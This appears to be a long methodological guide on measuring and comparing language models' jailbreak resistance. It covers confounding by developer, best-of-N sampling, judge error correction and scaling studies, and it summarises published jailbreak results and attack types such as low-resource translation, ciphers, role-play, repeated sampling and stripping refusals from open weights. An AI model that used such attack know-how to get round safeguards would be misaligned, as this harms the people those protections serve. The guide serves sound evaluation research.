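# How to Find Out What Makes Some Language Models Harder to Jailbreak Than Others

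## Why a ranking of models does not show what makes them resistant

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train the models behind chatbots and software agents to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to comply with a harmful request its developer meant it to refuse. To measure resistance, testers run many attacks against a model, and a judge (a person or another model) decides from the responses which attacks succeeded. The share that succeeded is the attack success rate (ASR), which is lower for more resistant models.

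Models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a November 2026 contest in which members of the public attacked 24 models. They broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found a similar gap when it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for less than about $14,000.

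People usually offer four explanations for why some models are harder to jailbreak than others: the number of parameters, the amount and kind of safety training, the filters around the model, and whether its weights are public. If size is the cause, a company can get more resistance by buying a bigger model, but if filters are the cause, it can put a filter around a small one. A ranking cannot show which explanation is right, because released models tend to differ in all four ways at once.

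### The layers of a deployed system

A developer starts by choosing an architecture and a parameter count. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is how many it has. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared models from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (0.5B to 671B). During pretraining, the developer adjusts these numbers on a very large body of text until the model predicts it well. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing anything. Every later stage works on a model of the size chosen at the start. That size could raise or lower ASR. A larger model may learn finer distinctions between harmful and harmless requests, but it can also decode a cipher or sustain an elaborate role-play that would confuse a small model, and attackers use both.

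Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from a reward for good answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches refusal, and developers differ in both the kind and the amount they use. One developer may show the model a few thousand plain harmful requests, each with a polite refusal. Another may train against live attacks, or teach the model to reason about a written policy before it answers.

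A system-level filter is a separate classifier or rule that blocks a user's input or the model's output without changing the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, gives Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example of such monitoring, and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment as an example of safety training. Developers deliberately combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A tester who attacks a model through the developer's own service therefore attacks the weights and the filters together, and a blocked request may look the same whichever of them blocked it.

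The last layer is access. A developer can keep the weights closed and sell use of the model through a hosted service, or publish them for anyone to download, run and modify. Publishing them gives attackers more options. AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply strip trained-in refusals from open weights, that whoever runs the model can switch off its monitoring, and that the developer can no longer patch a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of the Chinese developer Z.ai, which can guard its own hosted service, but those protections do not apply when someone runs the same weights on other hardware. However, publication does not change how a fixed set of weights responds to a fixed prompt. This matters for any claim that open models are "easier to jailbreak", because most rankings send the same kinds of prompts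 to every model and never modify the weights.

### Why the four causes come as a package

Money explains much of why model size and safety measures go together. A developer with a large budget can train large models. It also has more customers and more regulators watching it, which gives it reason to pay for safety staff and outside testing. It earns its income from a hosted service, where filters are easy to run, and publishing the weights would give the product away. A small laboratory more often releases a smaller model with lighter post-training and no hosted service, and so no filters. Safety practices also differ among the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and OpenAI with strong external testing. Comparing models of different sizes therefore also compares their developers'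 practices.

This tendency has exceptions. OpenAI has published the weights of its GPT-OSS models, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) ranked both the 20B and the 120B version among the three most resistant of 32 open models. Outsiders also can't easily measure how closely these traits go together. For example, Google does not disclose the parameter counts of its Gemini models, so Pal had to leave them out of the plots of ASR against size.

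Test procedures sometimes make the differences between models harder to separate. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. The firm reasons, soundly, that a motivated attacker would meet each model in that condition, so the results are useful to a buyer who wants to know how exposed a product is. But the procedure makes it hard to tell why closed models score differently from open ones, because it mixes the effect of openness with the effect of filters.

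AISI's most striking comparison has the same difficulty. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a working universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI links such progress to new safety training, real-time monitoring and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. Since these arrived over the same period, the two times can't show how much each contributed. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into defence. In data from a public attack competition, it found almost no relation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance (R² = 0.097, meaning that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation). The conclusion is plausible, but "effort" is nearly another name for the combination of safety training, filters and patches that it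 produces.

Rankings can still show that openness cannot be the whole explanation for differences in resistance. FAR.AI's hundredfold spread is entirely among closed models, and open models also vary widely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* ("First safety ranking of AI agents released"), reported on a test by the evaluation company Arena of 15 open-weight models working as agents. Arena ran each of 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times per model. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Arena tested willingness to act on a dangerous request rather than resistance to jailbreaks, so its figures are not comparable with an ASR, but they do show how much models can differ even when all are open. Openness may still have some effect of its own.

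### Effects, confounders and the causal diagram

A causal claim is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply the standard notation to language models: Y(a) stands for the outcome a system would have if someone set one of its features to a. Here Y is the ASR. If b is the alternative setting, the average effect of choosing a over b is

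E[Y(a)] − E[Y(b)]

where E means the average over the models and attacks of interest. With a = 70B and b = 7B, the expression asks how far ASR would move, on average, if the same developers had trained the same models with 70 billion parameters instead of 7 billion and changed nothing else. Nobody can observe both terms for one model, because each model has only one size.

A ranking supplies something else: the average ASR of the models that happen to have a, minus the average of those that happen to have b. Writing A for the setting a model really has, that difference splits into two parts:

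E[Y | A = a] − E[Y | A = b] = { E[Y(a) | A = a] − E[Y(b) | A = a] } + { E[Y(b) | A = a] − E[Y(b) | A = b] }

The expression in the left-hand braces is the actual effect of a on the models that have it. The expression in the right-hand braces is a head start, the gap that would separate the two groups even if every model in both had b. If large models mostly come from developers with thorough safety training, those developers' models would have had low ASRs even at 7B, so size would look protective whether or not it is. Randomly assigning parameter counts to developers would remove the head start on average, but parameter counts are not assigned that way.

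Frauen and colleagues give a close parallel. If a routing program sends hard queries to a large model and easy ones to a small model, the logs will make the large model look worse than it is. Frauen and colleagues call an effect identifiable if the available data, together with stated assumptions, are enough to determine it. If an effect is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help.

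A *confounder* is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, as query difficulty does in the routing example. The main confounder in a ranking of models is the developer. Release date is another, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. Li and colleagues found that a 14B Mistral model from December 2025 had a 40.2% lower ASR than a 7B Mistral model from September 2023. The newer model had twice as many parameters, and the company had also revised its training.

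A *mediator* is something through which a cause acts. Size may affect ASR through capability, because a model has to understand a request before it can comply. Releasing a model's weights affects ASR partly by letting users remove filters. Whether to hold a mediator constant depends on the question. A regulator considering a release wants the total effect, including the loss of filters. An engineer asking whether release makes the weights themselves less resistant has to compare open and closed models with filters off in both.

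*Selection* means that the way models enter a sample distorts the relations among their traits. Suppose developers release a model only if it is either large enough to attract users or exceptionally well defended. Every small model on the market will then be well defended, and size will seem to weaken defences, even if the two are unrelated across all the models ever trained. Simpler forms of selection are common. Headlines disagree about the safety of open models partly because testers include different models and different harms, so conflicting reports can each be accurate about the models they cover. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models fared worst, while *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, puts open and proprietary models roughly level on safety, except for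 biological risks.

An *interaction* exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, extra parameters might lower ASR in a model with heavy safety training but raise it in one with light training. To show this, a researcher needs at least four kinds of model: small and large, each with heavy and with light training. Researchers often use the word with weaker evidence. *JailBound* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 12B had higher ASRs than both the smaller and the larger models in their series, and suggests an interaction between scale, architecture and alignment. This pattern is evidence against a simple rule that bigger models are safer, but it is not evidence of an interaction, because the comparison did not vary architecture and alignment separately from scale.

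A causal diagram puts these ideas on one page. Each arrow means "has an effect on":

- developer → size, safety training, filters, openness
- size → ASR, partly by way of capability
- safety training → ASR
- filters → ASR
- openness → ASR, and openness → filters, since users can remove filters from a model they run themselves
- developer → ASR, by way of everything else it decides, such as pretraining data and release date

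The diagram shows the routes that connect each factor to ASR. Size has two. The arrow from size to ASR is the effect in question, and a back route runs from size to the developer, then through safety training or filters to ASR. Both routes contribute to the association between size and ASR. A study isolates the effect of size only if it closes the back route, either by comparing models from one developer that differ only in size or by setting the size itself.

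Some published explanations do not rule out other causes. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and training matter more than scale and architecture, and they interpret differences between model families as signs of "varying institutional investments in safety research". Their three most resistant models all reason at length before answering. But all three also use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, and they come from just two developers, OpenAI and Alibaba. The top of the ranking therefore cannot show whether reasoning, architecture or developer accounts for their resistance.

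*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four of OpenAI's GPT models with five smaller models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training existing models on a stronger model's output. When given harmful requests without a jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo had an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.7%, and the DeepSeek models had rates between 34% and 42%. Wu and colleagues credit OpenAI's more extensive safety training. They may well be right, but the two groups also differ in size, base model and developer. They add that GPT models lose less resistance as they grow, although they give no sizes for any GPT model. Among the DeepSeek models, ASR under one automated attack rose from 33% at 1.5B parameters to 55% at 32B. This seems a cleaner test of size, but DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Alibaba's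 Qwen and others on Meta's Llama, so the base model can change along with the parameter count.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, two developers each sell three models of different sizes. Developer A gives its models light safety training, while Developer B's models are generally larger and get heavier safety training.

| Developer | Parameters | log10 of parameters in billions | ASR (%) |
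|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7B | 0.85 | 60 |
| A | 13B | 1.11 | 62 |
| A | 70B | 1.85 | 65 |
| B | 13B | 1.11 | 20 |
| B | 70B | 1.85 | 23 |
| B | 400B | 2.60 | 28 |

An analyst who ignores the developer column fits one straight line through all six points. Size goes in as a base-10 logarithm, so the slope gives the change in ASR for each tenfold increase in parameters. The average log size is 1.56 and the average ASR is 43. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in log size:

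slope = Σ(x − 1.56)(y − 43) / Σ(x − 1.56)² = −25.4 / 2.16 ≈ −12

Each tenfold increase in size appears to cut ASR by about 12 points. The same calculation inside each developer, using that developer's own averages, gives

A: 2.58 / 0.54 ≈ +4.8

B: 5.96 / 1.11 ≈ +5.4

Among each developer's models, then, larger ones are slightly *easier* to jailbreak, by about 5 points per tenfold increase in size. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

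The reversal comes from the gap between the developers. B's models have an average log size of 1.85 against A's 1.27, a difference of 0.59, or nearly four times the parameters. Their average ASR is 23.7% against 62.3%, a difference of −38.7 points. A line through those two averages alone would fall by 38.7 / 0.59, or about 66 points per tenfold increase. The pooled slope is a weighted average of that steep fall and the gentle rise within developers. The weights are the shares of the variation in log size that lie between developers (24%) and within them (76%):

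0.76 × 5.2 + 0.24 × (−66) ≈ −12

Here 5.2 is the common slope within developers. Less than a quarter of the variation in size is enough to reverse the sign, because the developers differ so much for reasons unrelated to size. At equal model size, their ASRs differ by 42 points: 62% and 20% at 13B, and 65% and 23% at 70B.

If Developer A relied on the pooled line, it might replace its 7B model with its 70B model and expect ASR to drop from 60% to about 48%. ASR would instead rise to 65%.

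Adding more models would not have corrected the analyst's mistake. Sixty models in the same pattern would produce the same slope with a narrower margin of error, making the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Having too few models is a separate problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) concludes that size does not significantly predict robustness, based on a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models (p = 0.12). That correlation is sizable, but seven models are too few to distinguish it from chance. Even a significant correlation would still have pooled models from different developers.

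Even with the developers separated, the table doesn't show that safety training caused the 42-point gap. That cause is assumed in the example, and a reader with only the table could equally credit B's filters or its pretraining data. Similarly, the 5-point rise is the effect of size only if each developer gave all three of its models the same safety training.

Comparing models within a family, meaning models from one developer that share architecture, data and training method, is useful but has limits. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Across six model families between 7B and 70B, they found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, but large differences between families. This is good evidence against a strong effect of size in the models of that time. They also inferred that training data and procedures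 matter far more than size, which is reasonable as a broad statement, but a difference between families could come from anything one developer does differently from another. Pal included smaller models and found that larger ones were more robust. Within Qwen2.5, ASR under jailbreak templates fell from 70.8% at 0.5B to 12.6% at 72B. But Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones through hosted services, so the models differed in more than size even within this family.

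Researchers can do better by changing one thing themselves, or by finding models that differ in one known respect. The main designs are these.

| Design | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Several sizes from one model family, with the same training and serving | Parameter count |
| One base model with different safety training | Safety training |
| Several training runs of the same recipe | Chance variation between runs, against which to judge any other difference |
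| The same weights with filters on and off | System-level filters |
| The same weights under closed and open access | Openness |
| Regression across many developers' released models | No single factor for certain; it adjusts only for differences on record |
| An experiment that varies several factors in combination | Each factor it varies, and their interactions |

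## Measuring jailbreak resistance so that two models can be compared

All of these designs compare attack success rates, so they work only if the rates measure the same thing. Before running any attack, a researcher has to make six choices and apply them to every model.

| Choice | What to fix and report |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The list of requests, and the wider population of requests it stands for |
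| Attacks | The methods, their settings, and any model that helped to develop them |
| Attempts | How many responses the attacker may collect per request, and when the attacker stops |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word), response length, and the developer's standing instructions |
| Judge | The person or model, its instructions, its threshold for success, and its error rates |
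| Combining rule | How several attempts at one request become one result |

Changing one of these can shift an ASR more than most real differences between models do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the responses in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answer was. The study used only 50 requests, and nobody had validated the language model's judgments. But the refusal-phrase rule was wrong here, because in 31 of 50 responses that the researchers reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

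### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that the tester should define beforehand. That probability is the estimand, the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate. They define it with a threat model in three parts:

- *Success criteria*: an ideal rule s(R, P), equal to 1 if response R to request P really is the behaviour the tester wants to rule out, and 0 if not.
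- *Goal distribution*: the population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent.
- *Conditions*: the attacker's resources, information and constraints, along with the attack method.

If the attacker gets one response per request, the estimand is

α = P[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ]

where L(P) is the model's response and the probability covers both the draw of a request from the population and the randomness in the response. A real test replaces the ideal rule with a fallible judge and the population with a finite list.

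Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each ASR measures its estimand. Using the same procedure for every model does not guarantee validity, because the procedure can be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another.

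The list of requests alone can fail the second requirement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation of jailbreaks. One was a question about how to succeed on adult dating apps, which no provider's policy forbids on any reasonable reading. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model that answers the other nine may be less cautious than one that refuses them, but isn't clearly less safe.

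### How the number of attempts changes a comparison

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later try. Many tests count a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, a rule known as best-of-N. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose model A gives way on 2% of attempts and model B on 10%. Their best-of-N rates are:

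| Attempts (N) | Model A (p = 2%) | Model B (p = 10%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 8 |
| 25 | 40% | 93% | 53 |
| 200 | 98% | 100% | 2 |

The same two models can look similar, very different, or equally unable to resist jailbreaks, depending on N, the number of attempts allowed. If a tester allowed 25 attempts against A and one against B, A would look four times *easier* to break than B.

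Published comparisons have contained this kind of mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the 89% rate sampled 392 responses per request, across 49 sampling settings, and kept the best. The other attack, which automatically searches for a string of characters to append to the request, sampled only one response per request. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

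To find out how much of the stronger result came from repetition, they collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. The single-response ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests moved from practically no chance to a small one, so the average hardly changed while more requests could succeed at least once in 49 tries. In a second test, on Llama 2 7B Chat, they sent 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a very high temperature and reached an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model. Different judges produced the two figures, so the comparison is rough, but a new attack clearly has to beat plain repetition before it deserves much credit.

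The experiment also shows why a single-attempt ASR cannot predict a best-of-N result. Suppose one model complies on 10% of attempts at every request, and another always complies with 15% of requests and never with the rest. The first looks safer at one attempt (10% against 15%) but far less safe at 25 (93% against 15%). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that the ranking of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini likewise depends on N. Nguyen and colleagues also found a reversal on the model Vicuna, where an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led a science-fiction role-play by 64% to 32%, but the role-play led by 66% to 16% when they limited both attacks to five responses. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

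Best-of-N suits an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) also considers a rule that counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. This rule measures how reliable an attack is, and more attempts lower the ASR under it. Either rule is valid, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout. It is safest to report the ASR at several values of N, with unmodified requests repeated the same number of times as a baseline.

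### When the judge errs more on one model than on another

The choice of judge can reverse the order of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Models differ in how they word a safe answer, and judges misclassify some wordings. The earlier study noted that its judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's habitual safe responses as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

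Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. If the true rate of harmful responses is α, the expected observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

Solving for α gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

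α = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful responses exactly half the time. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the observed rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. Those figures imply the following error rates, from which the formula recovers the truth:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
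|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.46 | (0.46 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50 |

The correction works because it uses separate error rates for each system. If a researcher pooled the two systems to save on labelling and used the average sensitivity (0.83) and specificity (0.77) for both, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, widening a spurious 14-point gap to about 23 points.

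Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this danger. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When a researcher shares one calibration between models, any difference in the judge's errors between them is divided by J, so a poor judge magnifies it. Fiedler found a case with real exam questions where a shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. However, a shared correction can mislead even when the values are equal, as in the example above, where J is 0.60 for both systems.

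Harmful responses to jailbreaks are probably harder to judge than answers to the exam questions, which had answer keys. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with more than 6,400 human labels on responses from four open models. On plain harmful requests, the accuracy of one widely used judge was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27B Gemma model. These figures understate the judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But a judge whose accuracy varies between models can still distort a comparison of them.

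Best-of-N scoring makes a false alarm more likely on each request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, then after 25 attempts it will have flagged at least one response for 22% of the requests that never produced a harmful response. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a best-of-N attack appeared to be the most successful of those tested, but it became the least successful once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. The correction formula also applies to single responses, so a best-of-N study has to check its judge on the final result for each request.

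A researcher should hand-label a random sample of responses from every model, including ones the judge passed. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote which response.

### When a weak model fails without refusing

A small model may comply with a request for malware but write code that doesn't run. If the judge scores attacks by whether the output could be used to cause harm, this counts as a failed attack, just as a firm refusal would. The hypothetical models below show the problem.

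| | Refused | Answered, but uselessly | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Large model | 85% | 3% | 12% |

The small model has the lower ASR, although it refuses less than half as often. When it doesn't refuse, only 17% of its answers are harmful, compared with 80% for the large model. If it became as competent as the large model while refusing no more often, its ASR would rise to 48%. Its ASR of 10% therefore measures the harm it can do today, but is little evidence of how well its safety training works. This is a serious problem for a study of model size, because size directly affects capability.

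Ciphers make this worse. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a model too weak to read a cipher fails to comply for reasons unrelated to safety, while a stronger model complies unless its safety training also covers disguised requests.

One remedy is to score refusal and harmfulness separately. The scoring method StrongREJECT, which Nguyen and colleagues adapted for their language-model judge, starts from the right ingredients. The judge records whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

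z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A detailed, persuasive answer with s = 4 and c = 5 scores 0.875. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. The average of z alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, so researchers should report the refusal rate beside it.

It also helps to attack only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. Suppose model X complies with 20 of 100 plain requests, and a jailbreak succeeds on 8 of the other 80. Model Y complies with 2, and the jailbreak succeeds on 25 of the other 98. If each model still complies under attack with the requests it accepted plainly, the overall ASRs are almost equal, at 28% and 27%. On the requests each model first refused, the jailbreak succeeds 10% of the time against X and 26% against Y. But those rates come from different sets of requests, so a fair comparison uses only the requests that every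 model refused, and its conclusion applies only to them.

One refusal is also weak evidence that a model will refuse again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at an ordinary sampling temperature. According to their language-model judge, at least one attempt succeeded for half of the requests. In an informal manual check, the figure was about 42%. A researcher should therefore repeat an unmodified request several times before treating it as refused.

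Finally, a study should report how often each model refuses *harmless* requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Maple and colleagues add that developers may train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Placing harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would reveal this.

### Measuring effort instead of success

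An ASR ignores how hard the attacker had to work. If one model complies at once and another holds out until the tenth attempt, both have a best-of-10 ASR of 100%. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring the computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate:

C@0.5 = the smallest C̄(λ) for which R̂(λ) ≥ 0.5

Here λ is the number of steps the attacker may take on each request, and R̂(λ) is the share of requests broken within that limit. C̄(λ) is the average computation used per request within the same limit, with the attack stopping at its first success. If the attack never breaks 50% of requests, the value is set to infinity. The experiments allowed at most ten steps, so infinity means only that ten steps were not enough.

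Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model once over L words or word-pieces takes about 2NL operations, where N is the model's number of parameters. The total can include operations by the target model, a second model that writes the attacks, and the judge. Counting operations allows comparison between methods whose steps differ greatly in size. At each step, a simple template needs one response from the target, whereas a search for an adversarial string may test 128 candidates.

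The measure is better for estimating how much compute an attacker needs than for studying the effect of model size. Generating a response of 250 word-pieces takes about 3.5 trillion operations with a 7B model and 35 trillion with a 70B model. If both were jailbroken after the same number of attempts, the larger one would look up to ten times more resistant simply because each attempt takes more compute. A study of size should therefore also report the number of attempts. The problem largely disappears when models have the same size, as in Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison of training stages, where attacks sometimes took less compute at later stages. Low capability still distorts the result, since a model too weak to give harmful help would get an infinite resistance score.

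AISI measured hours of expert effort, which include the time a person spends inventing a new approach, while measures of computation do not. Hours also reflect the difficulty of getting past filters. But the result depends on who the experts are and what they already know, and the cost usually limits a study to a few of them. A team that attacks one system and then another also brings what it learned from the first to the second. For a fair comparison, researchers would assign experts to models at random, or vary the order in which they attack them, and give each expert the same goal and time limit. If an expert runs out of time before succeeding, the limit is only a lower bound on the hours needed.

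### Case study: the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops tests for AI systems. For version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside known single-message jailbreaks. Across the eleven attacks in the final analysis, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues call this 7.57-percentage-point difference the Resilience Gap. Using the same models, requests and judge for both tests is a good way to isolate the effect of the attacks, if the judge is equally accurate on plain and disguised requests.

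The gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop since then as progress in safety, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the two gaps estimate different quantities.

Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have detected the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the judge could not read. Maple and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish these explanations. The benchmark also averages over all attacks, which hides wide variation in their success. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other types stayed below 15%. An attacker would choose the attack that works, so a model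 that gives fewer unsafe responses under attack on average can still be easy to break.

The judge is a larger problem. When compared with human labels on 859 responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag about 38% of responses from a perfectly safe model, yet the benchmark's overall rates are only 11% and 19%. Correcting these rates with the formula gives impossible values of −59% and −42%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the labelled sample, so the published error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark's results.

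Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, which divide each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model. They reason that dividing absorbs part of the error common to all models, and acknowledge that error may also vary between models. But dividing does not remove even a common error. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, true unsafe rates of 5% and 20% would appear as 14% and 26%, so a fourfold difference would look less than twofold.

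The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary because they tested so few systems. One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating one of the attacks and tuning the settings of the others, which may have made it look weaker than it is. Google is the only developer with a model in both groups, so the difference could just as easily reflect who made the models as how large they are.

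## Changing parameter count within one model family

Many developers release one model family in several sizes, and a researcher can attack each size. Comparing models within such a series, or size ladder, removes differences between developers, which are the main confounder in a ranking. The comparison isolates parameter count only if the developer trained every size in the same way.

### Two questions about size

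Asking what more parameters would do to a model can mean either of two things. The developer could add parameters and keep everything else the same, including the pretraining text and the safety training. Or it could also make the changes it normally makes for a bigger model, such as using more text and more safety data and doing more testing before release.

Let Y(n, r) be the ASR of a model with n parameters and training recipe r, and let r(n) be the recipe the developer would normally use at size n. For a move from a small size n₀ to a large size n₁, the two effects are

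fixed recipe: E[Y(n₁, r(n₀))] − E[Y(n₀, r(n₀))]

usual recipe: E[Y(n₁, r(n₁))] − E[Y(n₀, r(n₀))]

The fixed-recipe effect and the usual-recipe effect are different estimands, and they can have opposite signs. Suppose a 7B model has an ASR of 40%, a 70B model trained on the same recipe has 44%, and a 70B model trained on the company's flagship recipe has 25%. The fixed-recipe effect is a rise of 4 percentage points, and the usual-recipe effect is a fall of 15. An engineer deciding whether to spend money on parameters or on safety data needs the fixed-recipe effect, while a customer choosing between the two products needs the usual-recipe effect.

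A fixed recipe can also be defined in more than one way. Pythia, a family of open models, has ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion or so tokens (words or word-pieces). That is about 25 tokens per parameter for the largest model and more than 21,000 for the smallest. Keeping this ratio constant instead would give the models different amounts of text. Safety training is similarly ambiguous, because a developer can hold constant either the number of training examples or the amount of computation used to train on them.

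### Pythia and Qwen2.5 under three attacks

The most detailed comparisons across model sizes come from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which tested Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Pythia models are base models, so they had no refusal behavior for a jailbreak to overcome. The researchers replaced each model's last layer to turn it into a classifier, then trained it on 20,000 examples of a task. The resulting classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers did the same with Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 14B.

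There were six tasks. The first two were detecting spam and recognising positive film reviews (IMDB). The next two, Helpful and Harmless, used human preferences between pairs of answers. The last two were artificial tasks that involved checking whether two strings match (PasswordMatch) and whether the first word of a prompt is longer than the second (WordLength). Qwen2.5 was tested on only the first four.

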